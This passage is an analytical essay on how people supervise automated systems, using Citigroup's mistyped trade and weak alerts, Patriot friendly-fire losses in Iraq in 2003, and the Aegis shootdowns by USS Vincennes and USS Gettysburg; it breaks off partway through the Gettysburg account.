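The trader found the error almost by chance at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. A risk screen that should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

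### Earlier warnings at Citigroup

The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had nearly predicted the accident. In August 2020 they reported that nobody in the region monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and that mistaken orders might disrupt the market as a result. That November, a trader on the same type of desk closed a pop-up that correctly warned of a price limit on a basket, later explaining that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, but Citigroup now had an example of a trader dismissing a correct warning out of habit.

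In 2021 Citigroup had a small version of Knight's accident. Its technology staff switched off one duplicate check in the order router, and a software bug also disabled several others, including the control against repeated orders. Four months later the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. It generated more than a million before staff cancelled the parent order by hand. The exchange spotted the problem. Citigroup's own monitoring had raised no alarm because the bug had disabled the control that would have triggered one.

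These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Citigroup's staff were working through many control problems at once, and the PRA accepts that they had fixed a significant majority of the problems the firm's reviewers had identified. Some audits also found that particular controls worked well. But Citigroup could have adopted a basket limit in London without predicting this accident, since it had used one in New York for nine years.

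### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks involved since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

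The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company a further €12.975 million (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The company had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024). Nasdaq Stockholm fined the same company 6 million Swedish kronor.

Citigroup lost $48 million in the accident, and its two British fines came to about $78 million, or about 1.6 times as much. It could absorb the loss easily, so the fines gave it more of a reason to change. Knight's SEC fine was a small fraction of its trading losses, which were already a heavy penalty.

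The PRA held that Citigroup's controls should have stopped the mistyped order. Citigroup's German company said the matter "arose from an individual error", according to Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*. It did begin that way, but every firm that lets people type orders should expect some of them to type the wrong number.

### What makes an alert work

Nobody had told the recipients of Knight's emails to read them. Citigroup's pop-up reached the right person at the right moment, but one click dismissed it. The regulators based their conclusions about alerts on accidents and audits and did not test other designs, but the failures are specific enough to suggest what a useful alert needs.

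Someone has to be responsible for checking automated warnings and acting on them. At Knight, that would have meant assigning a person to read error messages from the router and telling that person whom to call. Assigning responsibility was not enough at Citigroup, where the covering desk was formally responsible for the 284 alerts but had other work and little practice with alerts of that kind.

An alert must also be rare enough to deserve attention. If a trader sees a warning box ten times a day and makes one dangerous error in two years, the box will appear about 5,000 times and matter once, so a trader who always clicks through will nearly always be right. The remedy is to remove the warnings that don't matter and show the largest risk first. In 2018, Citigroup staff working through unranked alerts missed a rejected order until the closing auction was over, and the firm lost $2.7 million.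 Citigroup recognised afterwards that its monitoring tool should rank alerts by value, but four years later the trader's pop-up still had its most important line at the bottom.

Filtering alerts is also risky, as the 226 hidden alerts show. Grouping them is safer. A single message that one trader had just sent 284 orders worth $189 billion would have been much harder to overlook than 284 separate messages, and it would still have covered every order.

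A check should not rely on the same data as the thing it checks. At Citigroup, one failed feed disabled both the field the trader used to confirm the size and the warning about the basket's total. If a program cannot calculate the value of an order, it should hold the order until somebody supplies the value.

Overriding a warning should take some effort. The system could have required the trader to retype the basket's total value or, above a certain size, to get a colleague's approval. Either step would slow legitimate trading a little, so it makes sense only for unusually large orders. Managers also need to review overrides, and Citigroup's auditors had found that its managers were not doing so.

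Whoever receives an alert needs the means and the time to act on it. Knight's managers saw the positions on PMON but had no control that would stop the orders and no rule on when to disconnect the router. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so even with a perfect alert it would have lost a lot of money before staff could respond. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

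Such controls work only if they are set properly, and people tend to loosen them when they get in the way, as Citigroup's staff did with the price threshold in 2020. In the 14 months to February 2021, its derivatives traders changed the size limits in another system about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes were increases.

Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had cut the hard limit on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5 per cent and extended the daily-volume block to orders that went through the algorithms. It also introduced a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, the same as New York's. This limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but by itself it would still allow a basket 69 times as large as the one the trader meant to sell.

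## Misplaced trust in Patriot's target classification in 2003

Unlike the Citigroup trader, who dismissed correct warnings, Patriot crews acted on false ones during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard, after the computer had reported incoming enemy missiles. Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

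The Pentagon keeps the main American investigations secret. The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British inquiry's summary, and that of the F/A-18's loss is the work of Hawley, who read the secret reports when an Army general asked his laboratory to explain the accidents.

### From Safeguard to Patriot

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system against long-range ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once the crew had permission to engage, the computer ran the battle. A high risk of firing by mistake was acceptable because no aircraft fly at that height and one missed warhead could destroy a city.

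Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where the computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. The Army recognised this at first. When Patriot entered service, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had included that mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

The Army changed its mind because of ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews switched Patriot to automatic to engage Scuds. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army claimed soon after the war that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, a figure it later lowered.

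Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been poor evidence for trusting the automatic mode near friendly aircraft, because it would have shown that Patriot could hit missiles but not how often its computer would mistake an aircraft for one. There were signs of this problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, notes that fictitious targets appeared on operators' displays.

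In 1992 Hawley was working on a project at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using the automatic mode as it had in the war. He raised this with the people who developed the system and its training but "got nowhere", and he set out the argument in a paper. Twelve years later a senior warrant officer who had investigated the 2003 accidents told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

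Outsiders cannot check how specific Hawley's 1992 warning was, because he did not publish it, and the version he and his colleagues released in 2005 came out after the accidents. But the Army could have known of the risk without him. Bainbridge had published the general argument nine years before his warning, and the Army had its own test results. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting systems to their users, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Officials assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but never tested whether they could.

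### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display that indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the battery appeared to be the target. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply, and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

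The RAF Board of Inquiry that investigated the accident had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The Board first considered the rules the computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. These relied on an object's flight profile and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. The rules were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

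The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, so the crew learned nothing new if they took the missing reply as confirmation. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by checking an order's size in a field that had lost its price data.

The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado for two reasons, one in the aircraft and one in the battery. Coalition aircraft used both Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that some power failures gave the crew no warning. The crew could use the procedures for returning with a broken IFF only if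 they knew it was broken.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. The codes would have saved the Tornado if its Mode 4 alone had failed, but not if the power failure had disabled its whole IFF set. The Board found only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

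Because the equipment was missing, the crew also lacked information about other aircraft in the area. The Board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may have been timing different things, since Bertuccelli's outline of a Patriot engagement allows 10 to 60 seconds for identifying a target. The Board's figure deserves more weight because its members investigated this engagement in detail, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing. A minute would have been long enough to call the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds the crew could have done little except accept or reject what the display showed.

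The Board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Board concluded that these rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Planners had also set the Tornado's route back to Ali Al Salem without accounting for the Patriot batteries' locations and range.

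The American and British governments explained the accident differently. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a release on DVIDS, the American military's media service. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had several causes, including the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the IFF failure.

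The British explanation is better. Radios and power supplies fail in every war, but this IFF fault was fatal because the classification criteria and the rules of engagement together allowed a battery to destroy a friendly aircraft for flying a normal approach without an IFF response. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, later told SpaceNews that an official review had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. That may well be true for the Tornado, which would mean the design was at fault.

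### The F-16 that fired back

Two days after the Tornado's loss, the pilot of an American F-16 learned from his instruments that a radar had targeted him. He assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile caused no deaths or injuries, according to a U.S. Army (2004) statement.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the battery, saw a flash of white light and thought the Iraqis were firing mortars. In an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, he compared his time with the unit to "a bad science fiction movie in which the computer starts creating false targets".

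The pilot had made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. His equipment had correctly detected a radar, but he wrongly assumed it was the enemy's. Like the crew, he believed he was under attack and had little time to find out more.

### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

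This improvised safeguard was a poor one because an order to prepare a Patriot launcher had become an order to fire. It was like taping down the trigger of an electric drill and controlling the drill by its plug. The drill stays still while unplugged, but anyone who plugs it in to prepare for work starts it at once.

On 2 April a battery's display showed the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

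Preparing to fire and approving a shot should have been separate steps. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the director could have readied every launcher and still had time to question the track. Instead, his order to ready the launchers took Patriot directly from being unable to fire to firing unless the crews stopped it. The Army later added a separate control that requires operators to explicitly approve each shot.

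Hawley's accounts differ on how the missile came to hit the aircraft. In his 2007 review and in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he explained that the ballistic missile track had been false from the start. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest type of Patriot missile, which turns on its own seeker as it nears its target's expected position. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

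The official findings support the earlier version. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command concluded that two Patriot batteries mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, but its public summary did not explain why. Hawley's later account is a more convincing explanation because it describes a mechanism and fits the false targets that Riggs saw, though the public evidence cannot establish which version is correct.

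The two versions call for different remedies. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, narrower classification criteria or a working IFF could have prevented the shot. If the track was false, White's IFF might have worked and still not saved him, because the battery was not tracking his aircraft. The crews would have needed a way to learn that the missile did not exist, such as a report from another radar.

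People also disagreed about who was to blame. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unjust and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. In a press report kept in the AI Incident Database, White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

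The violated procedures are not public, so nobody outside the military can judge how far the crews departed from their training. The director's order was a mistake either way, but an easy one to make under an arrangement that commanders had adopted only days earlier.

### How a rare error produced 18 per cent

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. The figure of 18 per cent that Hawley and others quote is the share of engagements that had the wrong target, not the share of detected friendly aircraft that Patriot fired on.

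The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights for every missile engaged, which the panel rounded to 4,000 to one.

Suppose Patriot recognises every real missile and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile once in 20,500. It is then right about 99.995 per cent of friendly flights. Over the whole war it fires on:

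41,000 ÷ 20,500 = 2 friendly aircraft

Along with the nine missiles this makes 11 engagements:

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 per cent

The share of wrong targets changes quickly with the error rate:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements with the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

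The share depends just as much on how many missiles the enemy fires. In a war with 300 enemy missiles and only 1,000 friendly flights, an error rate of 1 in 20,500 would mean that about one engagement in 6,000 targeted a friendly aircraft. Trusting the computer would then be sensible, and checking each track might let missiles through. The Defense Science Board made the same general point when it found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. Whether operators should be told to trust the system can therefore depend on the war, even if the software stays the same.

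By the same reasoning, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that a track was a missile. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. If one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights in the war, compared with nine missiles.

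The danger was greatest when Patriot classified a track as an anti-radiation missile. Ten engagements were against tracks classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. If Iraq fired no such missiles at Patriot batteries, every alarm of that type was false, however accurate the computer was. Crews who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on the display.

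With only eleven engagements, the long-run share of wrong targets could lie anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent, by a standard statistical calculation. If a false track led to the loss of the F/A-18, that loss belongs in a separate calculation, because false tracks depend more on how long the radars operate and what interferes with them than on how many friendly aircraft fly past. The figures also leave out wrong classifications on which nobody fired, so the computer may have made many more than two mistakes.

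Patriot probably had far more than 41,000 chances to make a classification error, because several batteries could see the same flight. If all 60 or so Patriot units had seen every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. The Defense Science Board also put the possible number of observations in the millions and concluded that even very improbable failures could lead to friendly fire.

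A defender of the automatic mode could reply that the losses were justified. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, and Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. According to Bertuccelli, a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On those figures, a crew should fire at a suspected ballistic missile even if it is probably a false alarm.

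That argument is strong for missiles aimed at a crowded base or a city, but weaker for the Tornado, because the supposed missile threatened only one battery. It also does not justify neglecting IFF and communications, because better equipment would have protected friendly aircraft without letting any Iraqi missiles through.

### Training crews to agree with the machine

Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". But the British Board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". Both judgements can be right, since a crew can complete all the training the Army requires and still not be ready for an air battle.

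The American board criticised the Army for teaching rote drills instead of judgement. Drills suit jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, such as setting up the launchers, but an air battle has no such sequence. An operator who has repeatedly practised the response to an anti-radiation missile will perform it quickly, but may never have practised asking whether the missile is real. The British Board found this gap in the crew's training, which taught them to recognise threats in general but paid little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. According to Bertuccelli, the simulators for the operators' consoles did not include false targets either.

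*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) identifies several other faults in how the Army taught air defence. Courses had a fixed length, so trainees finished on the same day regardless of what they had mastered. Instructors assessed one task at a time, so a trainee could pass every task without knowing how to fight an air battle. In their units, crews often practised simulated battles without an expert to stop them and explain their mistakes.

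The same authors cite estimates that a person needs about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. These are general estimates, not measurements of Patriot crews, but the Army's practice fell short of both. Although Bainbridge had argued that highly automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, Hawley writes that the Army cut both the training and the experience of its crews after 1991. It often put inexperienced people in key positions in the engagement control station and at battalion headquarters, and its personnel system moved soldiers to new jobs before they became proficient.

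Hawley also criticises his own profession, the specialists who assessed Patriot's fitness for its users. He found that for 20 years they concentrated on matters such as the layout of controls and displays, while the operator's job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. When tests showed that crews were struggling, officials blamed training that units could improve later, but mostly nobody improved it.

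Much of this evidence comes from Hawley and his colleagues, who were arguing for changes in training and so had an interest in showing that the existing training was bad. But the British Board and the Defense Science Board, whose members had no such interest, also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily. None of these investigations compared well-trained and badly trained crews in the same situation, so they cannot show how many friendly aircraft better training would have saved.

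### Whether a badly trained crew is the same as no crew

Hawley claims that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He was more cautious in his 2011 essay, where he wrote that this combination *can* have that result.

The Tornado's loss fits the claim of misplaced trust fairly well. The computer classified the track, and the crew, who had no independent information about it, fired as they had learned to do. Hawley and colleagues define positive human control as deciding to fire through conscious problem-solving instead of automatically agreeing with the machine. By that definition the crew had little control, even though a person launched the missile. A fully automatic battery using the same criteria would also have shot down the Tornado.

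In the loss of the F/A-18, a person did more than fail to stop the machine. The computer could not have fired by itself while the launchers were on standby, and the tactical director's order made the shot possible. Badly prepared people can add errors of their own, and here the people and the computer together were more dangerous than the computer would have been alone with its launchers on standby.

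A proper test of the claim would need a count of the cases in which crews rejected the computer's advice, but no public source gives one. If the computers proposed 20 wrong targets during the war and crews refused 18, the two accidents would be exceptions in a generally successful record of supervision. If the computers proposed only two and crews accepted both, Hawley would be right. Riggs's description of false targets suggests that there were more than two, and therefore that crews held their fire at least some of the time.

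The claim also overstates the importance of training. Better-trained operators might have doubted that Iraq was attacking with anti-radiation missiles and waited long enough for the computer to reclassify the Tornado. But they would still have lacked the Mode 1 codes and a direct link to headquarters. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because it lacked the links to share tracks with other radars. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that commanders should at least tell crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them.

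Hawley himself doubts that training can solve the problem. He writes that he is no longer sure what an adequately trained supervisor of such a system would be, because people are so bad at staying alert and at stepping in at short notice. If he is right, nearly every crew has these weaknesses, and more training is not enough.

A crew makes an automated system safer only when it has information the computer lacks, and the time and skill to use it. The Army could have improved its crews' skill with longer and better courses. But the Tornado battery's crew also lacked information, because their communications equipment had not arrived. The Army would have had to deliver the equipment before putting them on duty, or keep the battery from firing at aircraft-like tracks until it arrived.

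## Crews that acted on wrong or missing information aboard USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

Two American cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. On both ships people decided to fire, whereas Patriot batteries in automatic mode could fire unless somebody stopped them.

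The main evidence on Vincennes is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. Central Command head General George Crist and Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral William Crowe reviewed it and added their opinions. All three belonged to the organisation under investigation, so their views on blame deserve some caution. Their factual findings are more reliable, because Navy analysts recovered the ship's data tapes and could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew remembered.

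### What Aegis shows a crew

Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers that follow many aircraft at once and share their tracks with other ships. The crew work in the combat information centre, which has four large screens. In 1988 the large screens showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. To see a track's altitude, range and IFF codes, an operator selected it and read the numbers on a small console display.

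Aegis did not identify an aircraft's type, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew had to infer what an aircraft was from where it took off, how it flew, which codes and radar signals it sent, and whether it answered the radio.

Operators could also attach written labels to symbols on the large screens, so a guess could appear beside radar measurements and look just as reliable. About three minutes after Flight 655 took off, an operator labelled it "F-14", an American-built fighter that Iran flew.

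### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter that morning. When one of the ship's two guns jammed, it turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment off the consoles. Flight 655 had just left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was 27 minutes late and heading for Dubai, on a course towards the ship.

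The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an assault around the 4 July holiday. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. Standing orders also required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had examined it.

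A sailor checked the airline schedule and did not find the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

The crew broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies but got no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

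Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He had told his superiors that he would engage at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An officer told him the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. He turned the firing key seven minutes after the airliner took off, and two missiles hit it about eight nautical miles from the ship.

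Some of the crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Two of them recalled reading its civilian code and telling the officer in charge what it was, though he did not remember hearing this. The captain of Sides also judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was going to pass his ship, but his crew's judgement shows that the available data could support a correct identification.

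### A military code from the airfield

Civilian aircraft answer IFF queries in Mode III, which military aircraft also use. Only military aircraft use Mode II. The Vincennes crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II with the code 1100. Soon after Flight 655 took off, the ship's identification supervisor saw that code on a separate IFF unit and announced an F-14. But the airliner had no Mode II equipment, and it transmitted Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight.

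The code most likely came from another aircraft. The IFF unit accepted replies only from a small area, which the operator set by selecting a track. The area did not follow the track unless he moved it by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers about seven and a half nautical miles in that time. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query, and the weather that day could have carried its reply unusually far. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had answered.

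The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF codes to tracks, never assigned the Mode II code to Flight 655. Another crew member, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but he remained convinced it was an F-14.

Crowe argued that the mistake was not critical because the aircraft would have been an "assumed enemy" anyway, and an attacker can switch off a military code or use a civilian one. He is right that a civilian code could not prove the aircraft harmless. But Crist found that the F-14 report convinced the officers and operators responsible for air defence, who then interpreted later information in that light. If the aircraft had been reported as "unknown", they might have been more willing to consider that it was an airliner.

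### One number for two aircraft

Aegis identified each track by a number. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, but USS Sides had numbered the same aircraft 4131. Within about a minute, the data link between the ships matched the two tracks and kept 4131, which freed 4474 for reuse.

About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then looked up the airliner by its old number would have read the friendly aircraft's speed and altitude. The tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before Vincennes launched its missiles.

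Fogarty concluded that no mix-up had occurred, because no ship had assigned 4131 to a second aircraft. His reasoning does not rule out a mistake involving 4474. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380. Yet two crew members recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shootdown gave 445.

The match may be a coincidence, and it explains only part of the error. The distant aircraft was above 11,000 feet, while the same crew members remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet. But reusing a number within minutes during a battle was an avoidable risk, even if it misled no one.

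### The descent that never happened

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed all the way to the point of impact:

| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
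| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | about 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The first and last recollections come from the same operator. He remembered the aircraft falling more than 4,000 feet during a period when it had climbed about 4,500. He described 7,800 feet as an altitude "I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

Fogarty's team offered several explanations. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The coordinator may also have confused range with altitude. He gave updates at every mile from 11 miles inwards, and listeners who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have taken these for thousands of feet. Crew members may also have misremembered when they saw a low altitude, since the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles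 hit it. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not settle how much each contributed.

The reports reached Rogers through the officer he trusted most on air defence. That officer's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had worked with and found reliable.

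The two reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not determine the decision to fire, given the many other signs of danger and the 20 to 30 seconds left. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Rogers was running out of time either way, because his missiles became less effective inside ten nautical miles. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, so Crist's view is more persuasive.

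### Whether the design invited the mistake

Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. Its makers had never claimed it could identify an aircraft's type. Fogarty said that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information.

The same officers' recommendations are the strongest evidence against the design. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, which could not display it. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. After visiting a mock-up of the system with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, he also suggested separating crucial information from the rest so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

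The small consoles gave an altitude but no trend. In the 22 seconds before launch, the airliner climbed from 12,370 to 12,950 feet:

(12,950 − 12,370) ÷ 22 ≈ 26 feet a second

An operator who glanced at the altitude reading for two seconds would have seen a number above 12,000 feet change by about 50. To tell that the aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the current one, while following other tracks and listening to a crowded voice circuit. However, anyone who looked at even one reading could have seen that it contradicted a report of 7,800 feet.

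The IFF unit had a similar weakness. After an operator selected a moving aircraft, the unit could still be listening for replies from the place the aircraft had left. Fogarty recommended a setting to make the listening area follow the selected track. The weapons controls also confused an inexperienced officer, who pressed the wrong button five times while his console prompted him to select a weapon. These errors did not affect the identification, but they suggest that the system was hard to use under pressure.

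Fogarty noted more broadly that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe suited the open ocean, whereas the Gulf was narrow and full of airliners. He also noted that naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could evaluate a target. The Army had a similar problem when it used Patriot, which was designed for one kind of war, in another.

Aegis measured the airliner's flight correctly, as its designers intended, but the designers had not made the most useful facts easy to see quickly. Displaying the word "ascending" on a large screen would probably have helped. It might still not have changed the outcome, because Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and the coordinator gave false reports even though the correct altitude was available on his own console.

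The Pentagon cleared the crew of culpable conduct. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, but the Secretary of Defense told him to withdraw it, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense file. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner take off towards it. The control tower could have warned the pilot, but that does not explain why the crew mistook the airliner for a descending fighter. The investigation also recorded that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the battle.

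### Two missiles over the Red Sea

Thirty-six years later, Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Press accounts of the document, along with officials' briefings, describe how the accident happened.

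On 21 December, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders switched some of the attacking jets to air defence. According to Air Force Times, this surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

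Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence but had not taken part in planning the attack. The carrier's air wing had written an air-defence brief, but it did not reach every unit involved. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unanswered, and people aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

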